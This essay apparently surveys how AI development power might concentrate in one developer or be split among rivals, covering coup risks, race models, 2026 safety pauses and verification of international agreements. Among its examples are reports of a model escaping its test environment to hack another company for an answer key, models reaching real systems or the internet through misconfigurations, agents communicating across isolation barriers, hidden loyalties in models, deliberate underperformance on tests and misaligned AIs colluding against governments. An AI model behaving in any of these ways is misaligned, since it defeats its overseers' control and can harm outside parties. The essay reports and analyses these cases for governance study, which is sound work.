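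Secretly making a model loyal to one person would be difficult today. Someone might hide a trigger phrase that makes a model misbehave, but a model that flexibly pursued one person's interests would take a lot of technical work, and colleagues would probably notice. Auditors also have some ways to detect a hidden loyalty. Davidson and colleagues cite an experiment in which teams searched a model for a hidden objective. The teams with the training data found it, and a team that could only question the model did not. Audits would be less reliable against a dominant developer, because outsiders would not know its latest techniques, and the AI it used to audit itself might share the hidden loyalty.

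The third development, exclusive access to the strongest AI, is dangerous even if no army or ministry has adopted AI. Whoever has this access could use the AI to design weapons or to plan how to win elections and weaken the courts. They could also try to hack autonomous weapons where armies use them.

Davidson and colleagues estimate how much labour this might involve. The largest AI company may have computing power of about 10²³ operations a second by 2030, and estimates for a human brain run from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. If AI were as efficient as a brain, the company could run between 1 million and 10 billion AI workers. Working all 8,760 hours of the year, they would do the work of about 5 million to 50 billion people. This range is too wide to forecast a workforce, mostly because the brain estimates are so uncertain. But the world employs the equivalent of only about 20 million full-time researchers,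 so even the lowest figure would give one company a quarter as many.

Access to models could also narrow within the company. Staff can now use versions with few safety restrictions. As models become more dangerous, a responsible company will give fewer people that access, but its chief executive may be able to exempt himself. Once AI does the research, ordinary employees will no longer need access for their work. The executive could then tell a model to do badly on tests, so that neither regulators nor the board knew what it could do. Restrictions meant to keep dangerous abilities from terrorists can therefore help an insider who wants to seize power. Davidson and colleagues recommend sharing such abilities with several trusted parties, such as auditors and different branches of government, rather than with everyone or with one person.

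They do not estimate how many leaders would want to seize power, and they are writing about systems far beyond those of April 2025. They suspect that many people who might seize power would act only if an easy chance arose. They are also more cautious than Cotra about private armies. They find it less plausible that a chief executive would secretly build one from the start than that his firm would become a huge industrial company and convert its factories to military production when the government tried to break it up.

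### Harm without a plot

A dominant developer with good intentions could still build a *misaligned* system, one that pursues goals its makers did not intend. In *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo points to the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident, in which a model used previously unknown software flaws to escape its test environment and hacked another company in search of an answer key. Defenders would have much more trouble stopping such a model if their tools were several years behind it.

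Having several rival developers does not guarantee that their AI systems will check one another. Cotra warns that developers are likely to train their systems in broadly similar ways, so several could go wrong for the same reason. If the AIs running the American and Chinese militaries were both misaligned, they might cooperate against both governments, even if their goals differed. Davidson and colleagues see a related risk that someone who staged a coup with misaligned AI could succeed for a while and then lose power to it.

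Ordinary mistakes would also spread further. If one company's AI designed most of an army's equipment and reused the same software throughout, a few flaws could leave most of it vulnerable. If an AI gives a bank or hospital slightly wrong advice, a second system of similar quality might disagree and prompt someone to check. With one dominant system, every institution could make the same mistake, and a weaker system's disagreement would be easy to dismiss.

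Some errors concern values, and no test can settle who is right about those. Kokotajlo worries that one to three companies will choose their AI's values in secret, and that a subtle bias in chatbots could swing elections undetected. Since his worry extends to three companies, having a few competitors would not remove this danger.

A dominant party could also make its choices last. Rulers die, their heirs disagree with them, and officials lose faith, but AI systems that kept following their original instructions would do none of these things. Davidson and colleagues cite an argument by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) that advanced AI would make it technically possible to preserve a set of values or institutions indefinitely. Other countries might be able to prevent this if the dominant party controlled only one country, but not if it controlled the world.

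Permanent choices would not be safe even if the dominant party had good motives. The philosopher Will MacAskill warns in *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think* (2026) that a permanent choice risks locking in errors nobody can yet see. Many governments in 1750 accepted slavery, and many of the people who ran them thought themselves decent.

### What one developer could do better

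The best argument for a single dominant developer is that it could pause development without being overtaken. It would need to persuade only itself and its government, whereas a developer with close rivals would need them to pause too.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) suggests that even pauses of a few months could be hugely valuable while AI is improving itself. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. After AGI but before far stronger systems, researchers would have capable AI to study and to help with safety work. A monopolist could also develop medical uses before military ones, and refuse some uses altogether without a competitor supplying them instead.

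Fewer developers would also mean fewer chances of a disaster. Suppose each of five developers had an independent one-in-ten chance of building a dangerously misaligned system. The chance that at least one would build such a system is 41%, compared with 10% for a single developer. This comparison overstates the single developer's advantage, because similar training methods would make the five likely to fail together, and because no comparable system could oppose the single developer's system if it were misaligned. Still, someone who thinks the first misaligned system would be uncontrollable has good reason to want as few attempts as possible.

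Regulating one dominant developer would be simpler than regulating several rivals. Inspectors could concentrate their experts on one organisation, follow its training runs from start to finish and write rules for the systems it uses. They would not need to prove to one company that another was obeying the same limits.

Having one dominant developer might also improve security. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) notes that a single project would have fewer security systems that could fail, and probably better government protection. But it would also be a more attractive target, and a large enough one could have more staff and buildings to infiltrate than several small companies. Forethought expects centralisation to help more against weaker thieves than against China, which has the skill and motive to keep trying.

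These benefits depend on the dominant party choosing to be careful. It could use its freedom from competition to test a system for another year, or to ignore a warning that would have driven its customers to a rival in a competitive market.

### Building a monopoly on purpose

Some people propose deliberately creating a single developer to get these benefits under political control. Forethought's best guess in 2024 was that merging Western efforts to build AGI into one project would probably do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power. Forethought stressed how uncertain this conclusion was.

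Pooling Western computing power might extend the American lead over China, leaving more time for a pause. But China might respond by pooling its own, and bureaucracy might slow the Western project. A government that had justified the project as a way to beat China would also find it politically harder to stop.

The effect on power is clearer, since a single project would concentrate it. Companies with rivals must sell good systems to keep their customers, which gives everyone else access to strong AI. A single project would share its systems only if its rules required it to. Forethought suggests letting several companies adapt and sell the project's models, and limiting the project's right to lobby or buy media companies, but doubts that such rules would hold once the project had enough power to ignore them.

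Forethought also says it could be wrong if governments can secure one project but not several, or if regulation fails to slow a race between Western companies. Its judgement also depends on how it weighs different disasters. It put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%, so someone who thinks that figure is far too low could accept most of its analysis and still prefer one project.

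It rejects the claim that centralisation is inevitable. High training costs limit how many firms can compete, but if AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train, two firms could split the market equally and both profit. Governments could also require the leader to sell access to models close to its best, or to sell the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power.

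By 2026 Forethought had published a more favourable view of one form of centralisation, a project run jointly by several democracies. *AGI and World Government* (2026) explains why Forethought wanted more than one country involved. If AI improved itself quickly enough, the first project to build AGI could become a world government in practice, because nobody else could resist its decisions. It would then matter a great deal who sat on its governing board, and a board answering to several countries would be harder for one leader to capture.

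Its detailed plan is modeled on Intelsat, the intergovernmental body that built the first global network of communications satellites. The United States would hold 52% of the votes and could decide most matters alone. Major decisions, such as which values to train into the AI or whether to release its weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of at least two-thirds of the founding members. Forethought suggests nine founders, so the United States would need the support of five others.

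Other safeguards are physical. The project would put half its data centres outside the United States and give leaders of every founding country access to a switch that could shut them down. If engineers could make it work, the project would also encrypt the model's weights and divide them among the founding countries, so that no country could take them on its own. These measures matter because a voting rule cannot restrain a government that has soldiers around the data centre. But they would have to withstand an attack by the country that hosts half the data centres, and perhaps by its AI.

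The plan has two further drawbacks. To get well ahead of everyone else, the project would train models with perhaps three to ten times as much computing power as developers would otherwise use. That would bring AGI sooner, which Forethought accepts in exchange for more control over when to stop. The plan would also leave most of humanity without much say, which Forethought admits is unjust. Forethought argues that moving from one ruler to a hundred million represented citizens matters far more than moving from hundreds of millions to eight billion. That argument is based on the proportional increase in people represented, not the number added, and it may not persuade the billions left out.

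*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), published by Oxford University's Martin AI Governance Initiative, also calls for a shared project, but for nearly the opposite reason. It addresses countries with real AI talent but too little computing power to compete alone. These countries can use American or Chinese AI, whose suppliers can copy their data or cut off their service, or they can avoid it and fall behind in industry and defence. A private firm can change suppliers, but citizens cannot opt out of a tax office or health service that runs on foreign AI.

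Abecassis and colleagues propose that these countries pool chips, researchers and data to build their own leading models. This would create a third centre of AI development alongside the United States and China. Development would become more centralised within the group but less centralised worldwide.

The main difficulty for the project that Abecassis and colleagues propose is scale. In October 2025 the United States had computing clusters equivalent to about 1,079,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, and the rest of the G7 had 79,000. The European Union plans five large sites with over 100,000 chips each by 2027, which together would have about half as many chips as the United States had two years earlier. Abecassis and colleagues reply that the project could choose promising methods instead of matching American spending. They also note that 87 of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers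 come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. But some of those 87 work in the United States, and the project would first have to persuade them to leave.

The cost is equally uncertain. Abecassis and colleagues project that a leading training run will cost $6.6bn in 2028 and that the cost will grow 2.4-fold a year, which implies about $38bn in 2030. Forethought assumes $1tn by the end of the decade in its plan. A group of middle-sized economies could probably afford $38bn but almost certainly not $1tn. For now they would also have to buy their chips from American companies, so a project meant to end their dependence would need the US government's permission to start.

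### What might hold a dominant party back

Chips and electricity are the most tangible limits on AI development. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) describes two barely controlled races, one between companies and one between superpowers, whose only constraints are financial and physical. Both kinds of constraint give outsiders some power. Forethought's plan relies on the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany being able to withhold machines and materials that chipmakers need, even from the United States.

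But an embargo mostly limits growth. Chips already in a data centre keep running, and an acceleration driven by better software would need few new ones. Cutting off the electricity works much faster. A government could do that within hours to a company on its own territory, but it would first have to know that something was wrong.

Courts could be too slow to restrain a dominant AI developer. Davidson and colleagues point out that complex antitrust cases often take years, and that American law allows a monopoly that has not behaved anti-competitively. A chief executive could also hide assets in subsidiaries and delay new legislation. Davidson separately estimated a 40% chance that, once AI fully automated its own research, better software alone would bring three years' worth of progress at recent rates within four months. A judge can order a company to stop something long before a trial ends,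 but the order works only if someone is willing to enforce it.

Dissenting staff are probably the best protection at present. No executive can build a leading model without many engineers, and any of them could refuse, resign or talk to a journalist. This protection weakens as AI takes over their work, so it may be gone by the time a plotter has a system worth misusing. Davidson and colleagues therefore recommend that separate human teams keep control of different stages of development even after AI could do all the work.

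The most serious objection to Cotra's account is that a government would not let a company get that far. Forethought thinks a private firm is the least likely kind of developer to become a world government, because its own state has far more force, can monitor it and can seize it. The Pentagon has already punished Anthropic while using its AI. This protection would fail if the company hid its abilities, or if the army depended on the company so heavily that commanders could not act without it.

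A government that seized the company would then control the same AI system itself. Forethought expects that a government that intervened late would set up its own project hastily and without other countries. The head of state would then control both the army and the strongest AI, and Davidson and colleagues count heads of state among the people most likely to stage an AI-enabled coup. Foreign powers could still threaten war or withhold chip-making equipment, but the company's staff and the domestic courts would face a much stronger opponent. The government would also decide who, if anyone, could inspect the AI.

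## The dangers and benefits of several close rivals

A president who took over one of several evenly matched developers would gain much less than one who took over a dominant developer, because the other developers would still have AI nearly as good. But competition also leaves each developer less slack.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small mathematical model of this worry, which shows how sensible teams that all fear a disaster can still make one likely.

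### Trading safety for speed

In this model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and some maximum µ, then chooses a level of precautions s, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). The team with the highest c − s builds its AI first. That AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The chance of disaster depends only on the winner's precautions, so a losing team's precautions do not protect it.

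A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 the team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The maximum capability, µ, determines how much capability matters compared with skipping precautions. If µ is 1, the largest possible difference in capability is worth as much as skipping every precaution, and if µ is 5, it is worth five times as much.

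Suppose two teams have µ = 1 and e = 1, and neither knows its own capability or the other's. Both start with precautions of 0.8, so each has a 50% chance of winning. If one team cuts its precautions to 0.79, its chance of winning rises to about 51%. A win is worth 0.8 and a loss nothing, so the higher chance of winning adds about 0.008 to the team's expected payoff. The cut also makes its AI one percentage point more dangerous in the half of races it would have won anyway, which subtracts 0.005. The team therefore gains by cutting its precautions, and the other team has the same incentive.

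The teams stop cutting precautions at 0.5, where a team would gain and lose the same 0.005 from a further cut. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither team can do better by changing its own choice alone. The chance of disaster has risen from 20% to 50%, and each team still wins half the time. With n teams, the equilibrium level of precautions is µ ÷ (e × n), up to the maximum of 1.

The race goes differently if both teams know each other's capabilities. Suppose team A has a capability of 0.7 and team B has 0.5. If A chose precautions of 0.6, its score would be 0.1, and B could beat it with precautions just under 0.4. B would take that risk, because A's success is worth nothing to B. So A has to cut its precautions to 0.2. B could then match A's score only by dropping every precaution, which would make disaster certain, so B has no reason to compete. A wins the race, but its low precautions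 leave an 80% chance of disaster.

In general, the leader can take precautions up to its lead in capability divided by enmity. A leader far enough ahead can take complete precautions, which expresses in algebra the argument that a dominant developer could take its time.

### Numbers, enmity and knowledge

The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster, averaged over all the capabilities that the teams might have:

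| Teams | Enmity (e) | Weight of capability (µ) | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 5 | 0% | 3% | 10% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 5 | 0% | 1% | 22% |

Extra teams usually make the race more dangerous. The exception is in the last two rows, where each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot. There, only weak teams take big risks, and with five teams the winner is less likely to be weak.

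Less enmity between teams always reduces the danger. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams could build trust, share discoveries, agree on aims or merge. Danger also falls as capability matters more, because a team then gains little by cutting corners. They conclude that funders might favour research in which recklessness brings little advantage.

The surprising result is that the race is never safer when teams know more about capabilities than when nobody knows any team's capability. When every team knows all the teams' capabilities, the leader can see how close the second team is, and cuts its precautions if the gap is small. The gap is usually smaller with more teams, which is why the risk in the last column rises from 10% to 22% as the number of teams goes from two to five.

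This result is a problem for anyone who wants outsiders to measure AI systems, because it suggests that an evaluator who published the strength of every developer's internal models could frighten the leader into hurrying. But it is only about knowledge of capability. The teams in the model can't show one another how careful they are or bargain over it, and knowing about rivals' precautions could make the leader less likely to hurry. Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy can get in the way of trust.

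In 2013 they thought ignorance was realistic, because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. Developers in 2026 can read one another's benchmark scores but can only guess at one another's internal models, so they are somewhere between the last two columns.

The percentages are not forecasts, because nobody has measured µ or e for real companies. The model also has one race with one winner, whereas real companies sell products along the way, and second place can be worth tens of billions of dollars a year. Losing is therefore less painful for them, which should make them more careful than the model's teams. But a team that underestimated the danger would cut safety by more than the equilibrium amount.

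### Slack in 2026

Anthropic has applied similar reasoning to itself. In earlier versions of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, a voluntary set of rules for managing catastrophic risks, Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, makes that promise depend on what competitors do.

Under the new version, Anthropic will delay a "highly capable" model until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". It will also delay if it has strong evidence that every close competitor is careful, so that it can match their standard. If a close rival is careless, neither promise applies. Armstrong and colleagues would expect the leader to cut corners in this situation.

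In the July update of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic reasoned that if one developer paused and the others did not, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic wrote that this situation had not yet arisen, and that it would strongly consider pausing in cases its promises do not cover. Anthropic (2026) had already stated in April that it was free to do so.

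GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* reports another reason for the change. Under the old rules, declaring that a model had crossed a danger threshold could force Anthropic to adopt very costly safeguards or even pause, so the company had a motive not to declare it. A strict promise to stop after a bad finding can therefore make a developer less willing to report one.

The new promises are narrow. "Highly capable" means roughly that a model could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost, or that AI has probably helped double the pace of AI progress. METR's estimate of a 1.9-fold speed-up at Anthropic is just short of double, although the estimate and the threshold may not use the same baseline. The promises also depend on what Anthropic believes about its lead, and the company admits it will often lack the information to know which scenario it is in.

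The policy shows that one leading developer expected rivalry to use up its slack, but within months Anthropic and its closest rival had both paused some of their work.

OpenAI was the first to act, saying on 7 August 2026 that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in an unreleased model called Astra and would slow its development until it had the right safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) noted that OpenAI's own safety framework required the slowdown, and that Anthropic had dropped its comparable pledge six months earlier.

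On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) revealed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, on the latest models it meant to release. OpenAI was also holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it tested smaller ones. It said that tighter security had brought "great cost and delays" to its research. Monitoring now adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models, and a less careful rival could avoid using that extra power. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had never before paused any development over safety.

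Two weeks later, Anthropic became the second leading developer to disclose a pause (Nolan, 2026). Its models had gained access to real computer systems during security tests because a test environment was misconfigured, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company stopped its higher-risk training environments for unreleased models for several weeks, along with outside cyber tests of those models. According to Gizmodo, the company had also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy since April, prioritizing that work over research where necessary.

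In September OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models, after one of them used a configuration error to reach the internet. The company then had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and fixed the flaws they found. Training resumed on 1 October (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026) after an 11-day pause (The Tribune, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*).

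So competing developers have some slack, but these pauses were short. The median lead on Epoch AI's index lasted about seven weeks, so a two-week pause uses up less than a third of it and an 11-day pause less than a quarter. Bostrom's hypothetical safety mechanism would take six months, more than three times the median lead. The August pauses also probably overlapped, so neither company lost much ground to the other.

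Both companies had selfish reasons to stop, too. A developer whose agents break into strangers' computers may face lawsuits, angry customers and new regulation. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, by contrast, a disaster hurts every team equally, so a careless winner suffers no more than its rivals. The pauses of 2026 show that rivals will take precautions against harm that comes back to them quickly. They are weaker evidence that rivals would do the same for slower harms, which would fall on everyone.

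A harder test would be for a developer to stop for longer than its lead while a close rival carried on, and none has done so. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, told reporters of an urgency to prepare for "the same kind of development happening outside of OpenAI". Anthropic now supports a coordinated, verifiable approach to slowing down, which suggests that it doubts how long it could slow down alone.

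### Harm without a careless developer

Some researchers think people could still lose control even if every developer had the slack it needed and used it well enough that no AI system ever disobeyed its owner.

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher then at the University of California, Berkeley, tells such a story in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021). Companies begin to hand management decisions to AI because it is faster and cheaper. Those that hand over the most grow the fastest, and soon they trade mainly with one another. Their factories, mines and transport networks become too complicated for people to follow or regulate. Eventually the companies use up or pollute things people need to live, such as clean water, although nobody chose that result. Critch argues that removing any one company would change little, because another would take its place.

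The alignment researcher Paul Christiano disputed how much of this could happen if the AI really served its owners. An owner's AI adviser would presumably warn him that he was about to lose his drinking water and help him reach an agreement with the other owners. On this view, the story is mostly about misaligned AI. Critch's side can answer that people often understand a shared danger but still fail to stop it. Governments have known for decades what causes climate change, but each still has a reason to let others cut emissions first. The disagreement is largely about whether good AI advisers would make bargaining much easier than it has been for people.

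*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a slower process that could happen without anyone planning it or any AI being hostile. Its premise is that institutions serve people partly because they need them. Companies need workers and customers, states need taxpayers and soldiers, and a culture needs people to pass it on. If AI can fill these roles, each institution can prosper while neglecting people. The changes would reinforce one another. Companies that earned their money from AI could lobby for looser laws, and a state that taxed those companies would have less reason to refuse.

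Pensioners are a possible counterexample. They produce little, yet rich countries look after them because they vote and own property. People who no longer worked might protect themselves in the same way. But pensioners also have children who work and who expect to grow old themselves, and nobody knows whether votes and property would be enough without their support. The argument is hard to test because no society has yet stopped needing its people.

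Competition makes disempowerment harder to stop, because a country that kept people in jobs that AI did better would have a smaller economy and perhaps a weaker army than its neighbours. Disempowerment could also happen without competition, since a single ruler could neglect his people.

Another danger is that AI systems with different owners might cooperate against people. They might want to because, as Cotra points out, similar training could give them similar faults. They would also need to communicate secretly and trust one another. The Tribune reported that in OpenAI's September tests, agents found ways to communicate across the barriers meant to isolate them. Those agents all belonged to one company, which had set them to look for weaknesses, so the result is good evidence that AI systems can make contact but doesn't show whether systems from rival companies would conspire. Programs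 might trust each other more easily than people do, because two programs could in principle inspect each other's code before making a deal.

Rivalry also spreads dangerous abilities. A developer can withhold a hacking model, but this protects the public only until another developer releases a similar one. Anthropic said in early April 2026 that it would not release its Mythos model publicly because of the cyber risk. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by six to seven months on cyber tasks. If that lag continues, withholding a model gives defenders roughly half a year to repair their software.

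The last danger is war. The political scientist James Fearon showed in 1995 why a state might rationally attack a rival that was about to grow much stronger. The rival may promise not to abuse its future strength, but nothing will make it keep that promise later. Research acceleration would make such shifts in power larger and faster. Bego (2026) writes in *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment*, a paper for the think tank Chatham House, that AI companies are working more closely with their own governments' armed forces. This makes other countries more suspicious of foreign AI, and she expects that competing political blocs could form around incompatible systems. Such blocs would have fewer shared interests to lose in a war.

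### What several rivals can do that one cannot

The simplest benefit of having several developers is that an army, hospital or tax office that distrusts one supplier can buy from another, and the supplier knows it. Bego expects a wider market to give buyers more choice and make countries less dependent on a few foreign firms. Switching still takes time, but the Pentagon could risk its quarrel with Anthropic only because other companies sold comparable systems.

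When there are several developers, a researcher who refuses to build a secret loyalty into a model can also quit and join a competitor. Resigning would be much harder if there were only one company in the field.

Independent systems can also check one another. Suppose an AI reviewer misses one dangerous flaw in ten. If a second reviewer had the same error rate and its errors were unrelated to the first's, both would miss only one flaw in a hundred. If half of the first reviewer's misses came from a blind spot that both share, both would miss slightly more than one in twenty. If they shared all their blind spots, the second reviewer would add nothing. Having several developers therefore helps more when they train their models on different data and by different methods, and helps little when they have all copied the same model.

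The same reasoning applies to debate, a proposed safety method in which two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question in front of a human judge. The judge has more reason to trust the debate if the two systems have different designs, since they are then less likely to share a reason to deceive her. People might even have some influence over systems far stronger than themselves, because human help could decide the outcome of a conflict between two such systems.

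With several developers, a serious failure at one need not stop all AI services. When OpenAI paused its training in September, other companies' systems kept working, and a hospital that relied on two suppliers could have kept going even if one had switched off its product. An attacker who planted a hidden instruction in one company's model would not reach another's customers. This protection is partial because the leading developers depend on many of the same chipmakers, cloud companies and software. OpenAI's agents found a serious flaw in Brotli, a free data-compression tool that many popular web programs include, and a flaw of that kind exposes competitors at the same time.

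Rivals can also learn from one another how to be safer. Anthropic promises in its policy to make a significant effort to match a competitor that finds a better way to reduce a major risk, if Anthropic could do the same at similar or lower cost. If a safety method fails at one company, the others can avoid it, and outsiders can compare the companies' results. A lone developer that used a poor method would have nothing to compare it with.

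Rivals don't have to be exactly equal to provide these benefits. A system a few months behind the leader can still find many of the leader's faults, and customers will switch to it if they are worried enough. The benefits shrink as the capability gap grows.

### Would several rivals stay rivals?

If AI research accelerated sharply, a short lead could grow into a long one, and the rivalry might end without anyone trying to end it. Bego sees forces that favour having several developers. Governments want AI that foreign suppliers cannot switch off. High defence spending could pay for AI industries in countries such as South Korea, Ukraine and Israel. And if investors lost faith in expensive leading models, cheaper open ones would help smaller countries compete.

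Investors put an estimated $7.7bn into defence start-ups in the United States and Europe between January and October 2025, more than double the total for 2024, but the largest American technology companies spent over $300bn in 2025 on data centres and other infrastructure. Bego separates the race to build the strongest AI from the races to spread it and to find uses for it, and she thinks smaller countries have a better chance in the last two. She also assumes fairly steady progress and sets artificial general intelligence aside, so her paper is a good guide to how the market may widen, but not to whether the widening would survive an intelligence explosion.

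The best-known proposal for keeping a balance through such an explosion relies on the threat of sabotage. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, calls it mutual assured AI malfunction. A state that saw a rival about to achieve AI dominance would sabotage the rival's project, whether it expected the rival to control the resulting AI or lose control of it. If every state knew this, none would try for dominance.

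Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that this is already roughly the situation among the great powers, because large AI projects are easy to attack. A state could start by spying, then secretly corrupt a training run, then openly attack a data centre's power supply or cooling, and finally bomb the centre itself. To keep such a conflict from escalating, they want states to make clear in advance how they would respond, to build data centres away from cities, and to let rivals see enough of their projects to avoid false alarms.

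The name recalls mutual assured destruction, the Cold War nuclear stand-off, but the threats differ. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an unmistakable attack, whereas under the AI proposal a state has to act on a prediction, before its rival succeeds. In *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr of the research organisation RAND doubt that sabotage could stop a project spread over many sites. They also think that a strike on a nuclear power's data centres could start the war it was meant to prevent. A leader who expected rivals to avoid that risk would not take their threats seriously.

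States may also find it hard to know when to act. Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that spies might miss an advance that came from better methods rather than bigger data centres, or might mistake ordinary research for a bid for dominance. A state would then act too late or attack needlessly. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that deterrence does not need precise red lines, and that it compares well with the alternatives. Vague threats worked for much of the Cold War, when each side could count the other's missiles, but satellite photographs would reveal much less about a better training method.

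Even if the threats worked, they would protect only the balance between states. OpenAI and Anthropic are both American companies, and neither could lawfully wreck the other's data centres. If one pulled far ahead, the United States government might see a national advantage and no reason for sabotage. China might see a reason, but it would have to notice the lead in time. If a leader three months ahead suddenly sped up tenfold, its lead would take about three months to reach its full size. A foreign government that needed two months to confirm its suspicions would then have one month left to threaten sabotage, wait for an answer and carry out the threat.

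## Verification among rivals

Threats of sabotage work only if a state notices in time that its rival is pulling ahead. Rivals who could see more of each other's work might not need threats, because they could agree to slow down together. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a report from Oxford University's Martin AI Governance Initiative, points out that states may be unable to reach a deal they both want because neither can tell whether the other would keep to it. It compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each act sensibly and both end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

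### Why nobody slows down first

Suppose developers A and B can each slow down to work on safety or keep racing. The table shows what each outcome is worth to each developer, using invented numbers.

| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows down** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| **A races** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

Whatever B does, A gets one more point by racing, and the same is true for B. So both race and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both slowed down. A promise to slow down doesn't help, because each would gain by breaking it.

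Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied the same comparison to American developers. It reported that their leaders increasingly thought a slowdown might soon be necessary, but that no company could risk starting one alone.

The dilemma changes if disaster is likely enough to make winning unattractive. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) models firms whose progress raises a risk of disaster that they all share. When that risk is high relative to profits, each firm prefers to stop if its rivals stop, and only then. In the table, racing alone would then be worth 2 instead of 4. A would no longer want to race if B slowed down, but it would still get nothing by slowing down alone. It would therefore slow down only if it thought B was more likely than not to do the same. In the model, firms that can't see clearly whether their rivals have stopped end up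 in a war of attrition, each holding out for the others to stop first.

Governments may face a similar choice. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) assumes that a state can either pause completely or race with a 15% risk of catastrophe, and argues that self-interest could lead states to a moratorium. The result depends on how much a state expects to lose if its rival wins, because a state that thinks defeat would be almost as bad as catastrophe has little reason to pause.

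### How checking changes the best choice

Suppose A and B in the first table agree to slow down and let inspectors in. If the inspectors catch A racing, B starts racing too, and A gets 1 instead of 4. If the chance of catching A is p, A gets 4 − 3p on average by cheating and 3 by keeping the agreement. A therefore does better by keeping it whenever p is above one-third, which is true even if inspectors miss six cheats in ten.

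This threshold rises with the value of winning. If racing alone could make A dominant and was worth 10 instead of 4, the inspectors would need to catch at least 78% of cheats. Penalties lower the threshold. If B and its allies could punish A heavily enough to leave it with −5 when caught, a 47% chance of detection would be enough. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper, lists possible penalties from sanctions and export controls to cyber or physical attacks.

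False accusations make an agreement less attractive. If inspectors wrongly accused an honest developer one time in ten and the agreement then collapsed, the developer's expected payoff from honesty would fall from 3 to 2.8, and inspectors would need to catch 40% of cheats instead of a third to deter cheating. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest that when inspectors find something ambiguous, they should first ask for an explanation, then investigate further, and only later demand a temporary shutdown or impose a partial penalty.

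Detection also has to be quick. If research ran at ten times its normal speed, a developer that cheated unnoticed for a month would be far ahead by the time B resumed racing.

### Proving restraint without revealing strength

Inspections could also reveal rivals' strength to each other, which can make a race more dangerous, as in the model of Armstrong and colleagues. Suppose two hostile teams in the model had each settled on precautions of 0.5 when nobody knew either team's capabilities, and an evaluator then published them. The leader would set its precautions equal to its lead, raising them to 0.7 if it was ahead by 0.7 but cutting them to 0.2 if it was ahead by 0.2. Publication would therefore make the race safer only if the lead was above 0.5, which happens in a quarter of such races, and more dangerous in the rest.

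*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, by Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager, examines how information affects the risk in races between states. Both the leader and a follower might react badly to news of a rival's strength. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports the effect in its title, so telling a follower that it is losing could make it reckless.

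A developer can prove that it is following a rule without revealing how strong it is, because the answer can be just a yes or a no. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, argues that new tools could make AI rules credible without forcing states or firms to expose their secrets. Such proof should ease the pressure to race, because each side can see that the other is not gaining an advantage by breaking the rule.

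In practice the two kinds of information overlap. A cap on the size of training runs lets each developer estimate how large its rival's biggest run could be, and a register of chips shows how much computing power each one owns. A rule that a model must score below some level on a test of dangerous abilities reveals even more. Rivals worried about this could write rules about precautions and computing power where possible, and show test scores only to a body that keeps them confidential.

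### What inspectors could check

Baker and colleagues concentrate on AI development that uses thousands of advanced chips for months. Chips are physical objects that inspectors can count, whereas a new algorithm fits on a memory stick. They divide the inspectors' job into four checks:

1. Developers really carried out the training and other computing they declared.
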